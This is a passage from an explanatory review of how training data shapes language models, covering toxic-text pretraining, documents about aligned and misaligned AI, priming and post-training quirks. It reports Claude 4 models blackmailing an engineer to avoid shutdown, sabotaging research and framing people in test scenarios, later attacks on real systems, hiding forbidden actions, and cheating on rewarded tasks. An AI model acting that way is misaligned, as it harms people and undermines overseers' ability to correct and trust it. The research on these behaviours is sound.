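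The solution was to shrink the Wikipedia collection by the same factor as the run, so that the trial repeated each article as often as the full run would. The estimate of the best share was then off by 10 percentage points instead of 85. But matching the repetition made the estimate worse for the smallest, 30-million-parameter model. That model did best with about 24 passes in the full run, and the reduced collection probably held too little text for it to learn from.

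Small experiments still have some use. *Olmix* compared how small models and one-billion-parameter models ranked data mixtures. The correlation between the rankings was about 0.9 when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but 0.73 when they had one million. Those rankings use an average over many tasks, though, and a rare source that only the larger model can learn may hardly affect that average.

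*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) uses small runs to predict how the best mixture changes with scale. At 700 million parameters, the predicted mixture did better than the one that was best at 200 million. But *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small models alone can't establish that their results will hold in larger ones. For a rare source, the most informative check is a larger run that tests whether the model recalls the added facts.

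## Text added to shape later conduct: toxic posts and documents about AI

Some developers add text to change how the model behaves once it has become an assistant, rather than to give it material to recall or use. Researchers have tried this with two opposite kinds of text. Harmful text, such as abuse from internet forums, might help a model recognise harm, so that later training can suppress harmful output more easily. Text about AI systems that behave well might lead the model to behave well too.

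### Why a rare concept is hard to suppress

The case for adding harmful text to training data depends on how a network stores concepts. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which give a point in a high-dimensional space. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more toxic the text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and some overlap.

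Li and colleagues call the overlap of one concept with the others its entanglement. If every concept i has a direction v(i) of length 1, then

entanglement of i = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

An entanglement of 0 means that a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that another concept lies along the same line. For example, if three concepts in a plane have directions at 0°, 60° and 120°, each has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. If the directions are 0°, 10° and 95°, the first two concepts have an entanglement of 0.98 and the third has only 0.09.

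When concepts are entangled, suppressing one also affects the others. Pushing the activations a distance s along v(i) also moves them by s × v(i) · v(j) along v(j). If the direction for toxicity is close to the one for medical vocabulary, pushing away from toxicity also damages the model's medical writing.

Li and colleagues suspected that rare concepts have the most crowded directions. They trained a tiny transformer, with four dimensions, on sequences from three random processes with 12 features in total. They made one process rarer than the others and repeated each setup ten times. As the amount of data from that process increased, the entanglement of its features fell sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. The lowest possible average for 12 directions in four dimensions is 0.43, so even the common features were far from ideally spaced. The experiment suggests that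 a very rare concept is more entangled than the rest, but not that adding more data would keep reducing its entanglement indefinitely.

### Forum posts in a one-billion-parameter model

To test the idea on real text, Li and colleagues trained models with the open OLMo-1B architecture on the cleaned web corpus C4 and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two random seeds at each share. The total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more toxic text also trained for longer.

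The added posts did little harm to general ability. When models were trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 31.2% with no toxic text and 32.8% with 20% toxic text. Both scores were low, since guessing would give 25%.

Li and colleagues then looked for a clearer concept of toxicity inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, for each of the 384 attention heads to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones using only that head's activations. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the model trained with none. The gain was more noticeable among the heads with the most accurate probes, which matter for suppressing toxicity.

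Activation steering changes a model's output during generation without changing its parameters. It shifts the model's activations along a chosen direction. In this case, it shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity.

The table shows how toxic the models' continuations of two sets of prompts were, scored from 0 to 100 by an automatic rating tool. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general performance.

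| Model and treatment | ToxiGen prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
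| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained with toxic posts was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic when both were steered at the same strength, at every strength tested. As the toxic share of the training data grew, toxicity after steering fell until the share reached 10%, then rose, but stayed below the clean model's level.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the toxic model's advantage, because strong steering raised its loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28. It is fairer to compare settings that do similar damage. Medium steering of the toxic model and strong steering of the clean one leave almost the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the toxic model does much better on ToxiGen, 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts. Its advantage is more convincing under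 light steering, where it matches the clean model's medium-steering result on Real Toxicity Prompts with less damage and does far better on ToxiGen.

The extra damage under strong steering fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that steering along a less crowded direction has fewer side effects, though the same nominal strength may amount to a larger push in the model trained on toxic data. The probe results leave this question open, because Li and colleagues compared probes only at 0% and 25% toxic data, while steering worked best at 10%.

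### Other treatments, larger models

The benefit depends heavily on what the developer does after pretraining. Li and colleagues tried two common post-training methods, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With DPO, the model trained on 10% toxic text scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. With supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3, a difference that gives developers little reason to add toxic forum posts to a corpus. A written instruction to avoid toxic output produced an intermediate gap on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the toxic model scored 24.8 and the clean one 31.0.

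They also ran an automated attack that searches for prompts to make a model produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, it succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests with the toxic model and 46% with the clean one. The 15-request difference could be due to chance, and the toxic model was at the setting that most damaged its general ability.

These results all come from one model size and fairly short training. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment. If the entanglement argument is right, 10% may not be the best share for a larger model, which has more dimensions and may be able to separate a concept that appears less often. C4 is also unusually clean. Most web corpora already contain some abuse, so a developer with a less filtered corpus might gain little from adding more.

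### Filtering harmful text out

Many developers instead remove harmful text before training, because a pretrained model imitates its corpus, as the untreated models in the table did. And if a developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model without steering.

Li and colleagues reply with two earlier findings. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) found that DPO leaves the mechanism for producing toxic text in place and only bypasses it. Li and colleagues conclude that if post-training can't remove the knowledge, pretraining may as well strengthen it. But Lee's finding also supports filtering, because an attacker can still use whatever post-training only bypasses.

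Tice and colleagues provide more recent evidence from models with 6.9 billion parameters, though the text they removed was about AI. Much writing about AI describes systems that deceive or turn on people, and they wanted to know whether a model learns this behavior from it. They filtered out general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of intelligent machines. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining corpus, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.

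Before post-training, the filtered model chose the harmful action in 31% of the main test questions, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After identical post-training, the gap narrowed to 31% against 35%. The filtered model also scored higher on tests of unpleasant personality traits before post-training. Tice and colleagues think it had learned too little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random guesses.

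The case for filtering is stronger when the danger lies in knowledge, because a model can't explain a dangerous procedure it has never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, reports that filtering can keep a model ignorant of a chosen technical topic, and that further training does not easily undo this. The case is weaker for toxic text, because a model can be abusive with everyday vocabulary and has to recognise abuse to avoid it. Tice and colleagues suggest that text on how developers monitor a model's reasoning might also be worth removing, because it could help a model work out when someone is watching.

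### Documents about how AI systems behave

The same experiments tested what happens when developers add text about AI conduct. The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning at odds with what the developers intend. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Random guessing would pick the misaligned action half the time.

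For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents, including news reports, research papers, lectures and film plots, about an AI system in a similar situation. In each document, the system took either the aligned or the misaligned action and had reasons for rejecting the alternative. The other 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents.

Tice and colleagues added the documents throughout training, only in mid-training, or in a short extra stage afterwards. Adding them throughout used about 5.5 billion tokens of the documents, and the other two options used about 500 million. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the questions that had matching documents. All the models went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

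| Added documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI, mid-training only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AI, final stage only | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI, mid-training only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI, final stage only | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The second row shows a result similar to the 4chan one, but in a model about seven times as large. Documents about misaligned AI made the pretrained model slightly worse, but after post-training, the assistant was better than one trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as Li and colleagues propose, early exposure may give post-training a clearer target.

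Timing complicates this explanation, because the assistant ended up worse than with no documents when the same kind of document appeared only late in training. Perhaps a model learns a concept of misaligned conduct from early text, but mainly learns what to expect an AI system to do next from late text. However, the model in the second row of the table also saw such documents in mid-training, and its misaligned choices dropped steeply at the start of that stage. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for the drop. Each row of the table comes from a single training run.

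Documents about aligned AI helped at every stage. Adding them only in the final stage worked almost as well as adding them throughout and took less than a tenth of the text, so developers who start from someone else's pretrained model can use the method. But in all three cases, post-training undid part of the gain. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, most of which taught the model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests and had little to do with AI systems that pursue their own ends.

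OLMo-3 7B, an open model of similar size whose post-training conversations Tice and colleagues reused, made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time on the same test without training on their documents. Better training of other kinds can evidently achieve about as much, and the experiment doesn't show whether the documents would improve a model that already does this well.

How far the effect spreads is also uncertain. On the textbook questions, including documents about aligned AI throughout training lowered misaligned choices from 40% to 6% before post-training, so the model had not just memorised answers. However, those questions had the same format and similar themes. The documents made little difference to broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness, and they did not prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

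Stories worked much less well than the matched documents. Tice and colleagues tried public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. They suggest that most of the text in such stories is about plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply an example from a quiet fictional setting to a high-stakes decision.

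Adding the documents also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The decline varied by test. On a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents appeared throughout training. There was only one run per model, so some of this may be noise.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic used the same approach on Claude, its AI assistant, after Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional scenarios where they acted on their own with software tools. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned about AI systems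 in pretraining, partly from science fiction. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on similar scenarios. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. The next table compares this dataset with their others. The last column gives the average rate of misbehaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios.

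| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, a user faces the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model has no tools and nobody threatens to shut it down, so this data is much further from the test than the other sets. It achieved as much with one twenty-eighth of the tokens.

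The advice worked because of the quality of its answers, not their distance from the test. Claude wrote the advice in several steps, and in the last it revised each answer against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no added data, even though the dataset was just as far from the test. The examples close to the test also worked much better once their answers explained the choice.

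The advice dataset, which was less like the test, did have an advantage on a separate audit that uses automated conversations to look for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on it did best overall, while training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic did not train on those scenarios.

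A developer who trains a model on cases like those in a test can no longer use the test as a warning sign, because the score improves whether or not the model has become safer in other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text with no conversation in it. Some documents explained or discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI characters who act in line with it. None of the stories targeted blackmail. With a large set of both kinds, followed by a little ordinary chat training, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than in the table because these experiments began from a pretrained model and measured blackmail alone.)

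When Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the documents as questions and answers containing the same information, models trained on these chats recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more than models trained on the documents. The researchers suggest that pretraining has accustomed the model to learning facts from documents, while a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach it to make things up.

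About 12,000 of the stories showed a character setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated what went on in its mind. Adding these to the other documents lowered misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. This seems at odds with the poor results from Tice and colleagues' stories. The models and tests differ, but the narration may also matter, because it gives the reasons for an action along with the action. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories are necessary.

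The gains also persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good responses. A small Claude model that had first trained on the constitution documents stayed ahead of one that had not, and both kept improving. Kutasov and colleagues also added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed to simple chat tasks involving harmful requests. Reinforcement learning on these tasks then improved performance on the blackmail and sabotage tests faster, although the users' requests were unchanged.

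### How far good conduct generalises

Seven months later, however, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The first dataset of similar scenarios fits Lindsey's description, since it barely improved results even on the test it imitated. The advice dataset was the best of many that Kutasov and colleagues compared on the same three scenarios, so its score there partly reflects selection. Its better result on the separate audit is stronger evidence, but that audit also covers a limited set of situations, and Anthropic ran it on its own models.

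Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5. Lindsey nevertheless gives recent misbehaviour by Claude and other systems as one reason for the interpretability team's new priorities. Examples include attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating. A few million tokens of good advice may need to counteract a much larger amount of training that rewards success at any task.

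A model may also learn the constitution without fully adopting it. Models trained on the documents gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Recognition and imitation compared

The experiments by Tice and colleagues compare the two strategies fairly directly, because the documents about good and bad conduct covered the same situations and the models had the same post-training. Good examples worked better, at least on questions that resembled them. When a standing instruction told the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained without added documents made misaligned choices 33.5% of the time. Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout training lowered this to 20.9%, and adding documents about aligned AI lowered it to 9.3%.

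Documents about good conduct improved the model before any post-training, so they depend less on later steps than toxic posts or documents about misaligned AI do. Those two both made the pretrained model worse, and any benefit appeared only after further treatment, which may work poorly, as supervised fine-tuning did with the toxic posts, or which a user may leave out. The weakness of documents about good conduct is harder to notice, because a model may behave well only in situations like those in the documents, which are also the situations a developer is most likely to test.

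The most useful examples of good behavior also describe a good deal of bad behavior. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents show an AI system considering a misaligned action before rejecting it. After being trained on ethical advice, Claude named blackmail as an option in its written reasoning in the blackmail scenario, explained why it would be wrong and accepted the shutdown. The model learns from the same text what the harmful choice looks like and how to respond to it, whereas the forum posts show only the harmful choice.

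Explicit labels can also supply the second part, and adding them takes less work than writing new documents. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) labeled training texts as toxic or non-toxic, then prompted the model for non-toxic text. When Li and colleagues tried this, toxicity fell to 19.0 on ToxiGen but only to 30.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts, so the model had not learned to apply the label everywhere.

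The choice also depends on how much of the training a developer controls. A developer who pretrains a model can test whether a small share of harmful text makes later correction easier. For one who starts from a finished pretrained model, the late-stage results support adding good examples, since adding the same amount of text about misaligned AI left the assistant worse than adding none.

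## One surprising text inserted into training

Anthropic used about three million tokens of advice to change how Claude behaves. A far smaller addition can also change a model's behaviour on other subjects. After training on one short text in which joy was vermilion, a language model began to give vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water.

Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this spread "priming", a term from psychology. They could predict it from the probability the model gave the word before training. That probability depends on the model, so it may not match a reader's sense of what is strange.

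### Measuring how far a word spreads

Sun and colleagues used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts. Each contains one of 12 keywords naming a colour, place, job or food, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "teacher" and "haggis". Each keyword has ten texts at each of 11 levels of strangeness, from plain facts to stories with their words in random order. One false encyclopedia entry describes a compass that measures the temperature of geysers and points to the nearest haggis.

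They ran a separate experiment for each text. While a model trained on ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles in batches of eight samples, the text replaced one of the eight for 20 to 40 consecutive steps. They then compared the keyword's probability before and after, using two scores:

memorisation score = P_after(keyword | original context) / P_before(keyword | original context)

priming score = average over test prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

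The original context is the part of the text before the keyword. The test prompts are unrelated to the text but share the keyword's theme, so if the keyword is a colour, they are about other colours. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Words before "vermilion" | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text about joy | 0.00001 | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| The colour of sand is | 0.00002 | 0.008 | 400 |
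| The colour of polluted water is | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 |
| The colour of human skin is | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 100 |

The memorisation score is 60,000, and the priming score, which is the average of the last three ratios, is 200. Even with a priming score of 200, the model would rarely write "vermilion" in answer to these prompts. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled the models' answers, and the keyword appeared more often when the score was higher. In some cases it replaced an answer to which the model had given a high probability, such as grey for sand. One model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

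### A threshold near one in a thousand

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements of each text taken before training, including its length, its readability and the model's loss on the whole text. The keyword's probability had the strongest correlation with priming. The word usually spread to other prompts when its probability was below about 10⁻³, and there was very little priming above that threshold.

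The pattern held for two sizes of PaLM 2, for an instruction-tuned version of it called FLAN, and for Gemma 2B and Llama 7B. The 110 texts for each keyword share the same test prompts and starting model, so their priming scores have identical denominators, and the pattern is not a by-product of dividing by small numbers. The 10⁻³ threshold was only observed in the graphs, though, and no theory predicts that value.

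The relationship between probability and priming held even when the text appeared in only one batch out of 50. With one appearance every 20 batches, three appearances were enough to produce the relationship. When two texts with different themes were inserted into the same training run, each keyword spread as much as it had when its text was inserted alone.

Priming was much weaker outside the keyword's theme, though still present. A text about vermilion joy had little effect on prompts about countries or jobs. The link between probability and priming was also much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the text in the model's prompt instead of training the model on it.

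### Why large gradients are only part of the explanation

The correction for each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token, so improbable tokens produce larger gradients. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, under mild assumptions, the size of a token's gradient at every layer of a network lies between two multiples of 1 − p. They studied reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, but in their proof they treat the objective as a weighted version of the usual loss.

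They also found that training only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of likely tokens more than training on those likely tokens did.

This doesn't explain the threshold, because 1 − p hardly changes at small probabilities. It is 0.99 for a word with probability 0.01 and 0.99999 for a word with probability 0.00001. The first training step is therefore about the same size for both words, although only the less probable one is below the threshold.

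The total change over many steps differs more between likely and unlikely words. To reach a probability of 0.5, a word that starts at 0.1 needs a fivefold increase, while one that starts at 0.00001 needs a 50,000-fold increase. The unlikely word goes on producing large corrections well after the likelier one has stopped. If this caused priming, a keyword should spread more as the model memorises the text.

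Sun and colleagues tracked memorisation and priming over the first five training steps. The two rose together in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Architecture can't fully explain the difference, because FLAN has the same architecture as PaLM 2 and its relationship between the two also differed significantly from PaLM 2's. They conclude that the mechanism is still unknown.

A model may give a token low probability because its prediction is uncertain or because it strongly favors a different token. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, distinguish these cases by entropy, which is low when most of the probability is on a few tokens. They fine-tuned models on mathematics and ignored the loss on tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the decline in general ability.

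They attribute the damage to very large gradients when the model is confident of another word. But Yang and colleagues' bounds imply that, for the same p, the gradient at the model's output is then at most about 1.4 times as large as when the model is unsure. The direction of the change probably matters more than its size, because an update against a confident prediction has to push down one particular word, which the model may need elsewhere.

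More direct evidence comes from *MixSD* (2026), which fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on invented facts and measured how much they forgot. Forgetting correlated only weakly with the overall size of the parameter change (0.02 to 0.34), but more strongly with how concentrated the change was in the parameters to which the model's predictions are most sensitive (0.56 to 0.82).

### New facts and wrong answers to old questions

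Priming concerns one word, but training on many new facts can also make a model wrongly answer questions it used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, count these errors as hallucinations, though the term usually covers any false statement a model presents as fact. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it could not answer at all.

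Accuracy on other familiar questions rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

To find out which old facts were at risk, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as Bergadena (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Two intermediate sets replaced part of each blended name with pieces of an identifier. The table shows the results with 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities, measured before fine-tuning.

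| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Blended, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Blended, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Blended | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million facts, the fall was 39 points for blended names and at most 4 for random identifiers. The countries were equally arbitrary in both cases, so surprise alone can't explain the difference. A shortage of capacity can't explain it either, because the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

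Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory in which each subject has a key, a list of numbers that represents it. A training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old subject by roughly

change in score = η × a × (k(new) · k(old))

η is again the step size, and k(new) and k(old) are the keys of the two subjects. The factor *a* depends on how much the update favours that answer, and is close to zero if the model already predicted the new fact. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece because the two keys overlap. In this account, surprise affects how strong the push is, and overlap determines which old facts it reaches. That would explain why "vermilion" spread mainly to prompts about colours, but not why there is a threshold at 10⁻³.

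The overlap may be in wording more than in meaning. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a subject, and taught the model about some of these people before fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute were about unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. In reworded versions of their reasoning tasks, errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training examples.

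A few unfamiliar examples did severe damage when the training data had no familiar examples of the same attribute, but much less when it had plenty. The vermilion experiment is probably closer to the first case, since a typical batch of instructions has few sentences about colours to counteract the new one. Dang and colleagues also found that adding a small number of familiar facts late in training repaired much of the damage. The model had come to attend less to the name of the person in the question, and the familiar facts restored that attention.

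Removing all unfamiliar facts from training answers can make a model refuse more requests. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) varied the share of factual claims in training answers that were already familiar to a four-billion-parameter model. When all of them were familiar, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it later wrote were correct, compared with 39.5% when half were familiar and 39.1% when none were. But the model also refused 214 of 500 biography requests when all were familiar, compared with 13 when half were, and its total number of correct claims fell from 4,268 to 2,679. Part of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer difficult questions.

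### Making the keyword less surprising

If low probability causes priming, raising the keyword's probability without changing the fact should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this with what they call stepping-stone texts:

1. Find a keyword to which the model gives a very low probability.
2. Have a language model rewrite the passage so that closely related words lead up to the keyword.
3. Train on the rewritten passage.

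One original text claimed that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange, which makes the word "vermilion" much less surprising when it follows as the more accurate name.

The researchers applied stepping stones to the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 texts in total. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Choosing the most extreme texts can exaggerate an improvement, because some of their high scores may have been due to chance. However, ordinary rewording and adding the consequences of the claim both reduced priming less than stepping stones did.

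This is the best evidence that probability causes priming and doesn't just correlate with it, but it may overstate the practical benefit. The rewritten text spreads the surprise over several words, while the priming score measures only the keyword. The score would therefore not show whether a model that stopped calling sand vermilion had started calling it red-orange instead.

*MixSD* uses a related method for larger sets of facts. The model writes its own training answers with the new fact in its prompt, except that each token has a set probability of being sampled without the fact. The answers still contain the fact, but mostly in words the model was likely to use anyway. Tokens with a probability below about 0.0003 made up 27% to 42% of the original answers, compared with 4% to 8% of the answers the model wrote when it sampled without the fact 30% of the time.

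Ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of invented facts lowered an eight-billion-parameter model's average score on five general tests from 72.2% to 46.1%. Mixing the model's own answers into the training data kept the average at 70.0%, and the model still recalled 99% of the facts. It also reduced an effect that resembles priming, in which invented names appear in answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on a larger set of facts, about half of a smaller model's wrong answers on MMLU contained such names, compared with at most 3.4% when the model's own answers were mixed in.

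Other methods leave the text unchanged and reduce the influence of its most surprising tokens. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) ignored the most surprising 20% to 24% of tokens, which almost eliminated the loss of other skills. This suits teaching a skill, but in a new fact the surprising token is often the fact itself. If the new fact is that joy is vermilion, a model that ignores "vermilion" can't learn it. *InfoSFT* (2026) instead gives the most weight to tokens of medium probability, and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting.

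### Discarding the largest parameter changes

Sun and colleagues found their other remedy by accident. They were testing whether a model could keep what it had learned if they kept only the largest parameter changes. Keeping the largest 15% preserved both memorisation and priming. Keeping the next 15% instead reduced priming, so they tried the opposite of the usual practice:

1. Save a copy of the parameters before the insertions.
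2. Train for 20 steps and calculate how much each parameter has changed.
3. Return the 8% of parameters with the largest changes to their saved values, and keep the other changes.

The table compares the median reduction in priming with that from stepping-stone texts.

| Remedy | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone texts | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Discarding the largest 8% of changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

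Memorisation was largely intact, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Discarding only 4% of the changes had a mild effect. Sun and colleagues don't know why the method works. The largest changes may be in parameters that many prompts depend on, while the smaller ones are enough to store the text.

Limiting parameter changes in general does not seem to be enough. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised all movement away from an earlier version of the model, it either forgot about as much as before or learned fewer new facts. Penalising changes in the model's output worked better. They trained the model on familiar questions for one pass, saved a copy, then added the new facts while penalising predictions that diverged from the copy's. Accuracy on other familiar questions fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

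### From batches of eight to full-scale training

In Sun and colleagues' main experiments, the inserted text made up 12.5% of every batch. When it appeared once every 50 batches, it made up only 0.25% of the training data, which is closer to a realistic share for rare data. But it still had 12.5% of the weight in each training step that included it. In a batch of 1,000 samples, it would have 0.1% of the weight, and the other 999 samples might counteract much of its effect. The spacing experiments don't test this because they varied how often the text appeared, not the batch size.

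Sun and colleagues also inserted at most two surprising texts at a time, whereas large corpora contain many. Thousands of such texts might reinforce each other if they share a theme, as the blended place names did, or cancel out if they support different answers. The model would never learn some of them, like the rare biographies in web text, so their effects would be unlikely to spread.

The size of the model probably matters too. In *MixSD*, models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters kept 25%, 52% and 64% of their original scores on general tests after ordinary fine-tuning on the small set of invented facts. Surprising tokens can still harm larger models. When Diao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on mathematics, its average on general tests fell by 3.2 points. It fell by 1.1 points when they gave less weight to tokens on which the model was already confident.

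Sun and colleagues also tested each model as soon as the insertions ended, so their results don't show how long priming lasts. Months of further pretraining might erase it. The findings apply most directly to small fine-tuning runs, where a developer may use batches of eight, train on the same text several times and release the model soon afterwards.

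## Unwanted behaviour in released models traced to parts of their post-training data

Sun and colleagues knew which text they had inserted into training. People who notice odd behaviour in a released assistant have to trace it back to the training data, which usually combines many sets built for different purposes, such as teaching the model to write code, refuse dangerous requests or correct users who are wrong.

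Each set also has accidental features, because its prompts often come from a single source or follow a few templates. If the prompts in a coding set use unusually formal language, a model may learn to respond to formal language with code. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) names the problem after these separate chunks of data and reports apparent cases in every model tested.

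### How an accidental feature becomes a cue

Training examples rarely include cases where the trained behaviour should not apply. Suppose a developer adds 250 questions of the form "When did X invent Y?", each with a false premise and an answer that points out the mistake. A model could learn to reject false premises, or it could learn to reject the premise of any question in this form. Both rules give the same loss on the 250 examples, so the examples do not favour the one the developer intended. The rule about form may even be easier to learn, since it requires no knowledge of who invented what.

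Some released models seem to respond to the form of a prompt in this way. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In another test, the user said they had accidentally locked their son in his room and his friend was crying. Claude Opus 4.5 called this an "amusing little riddle" and answered that the boy was a donkey.

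Each reply would have suited a different prompt, since a firm correction is right for a false sum and a playful answer is right for a riddle. Haiku gave the correct sum while denying it, so it could do the arithmetic. Something in the prompt's wording had apparently triggered the wrong behaviour.

### Searching for prompts that fail

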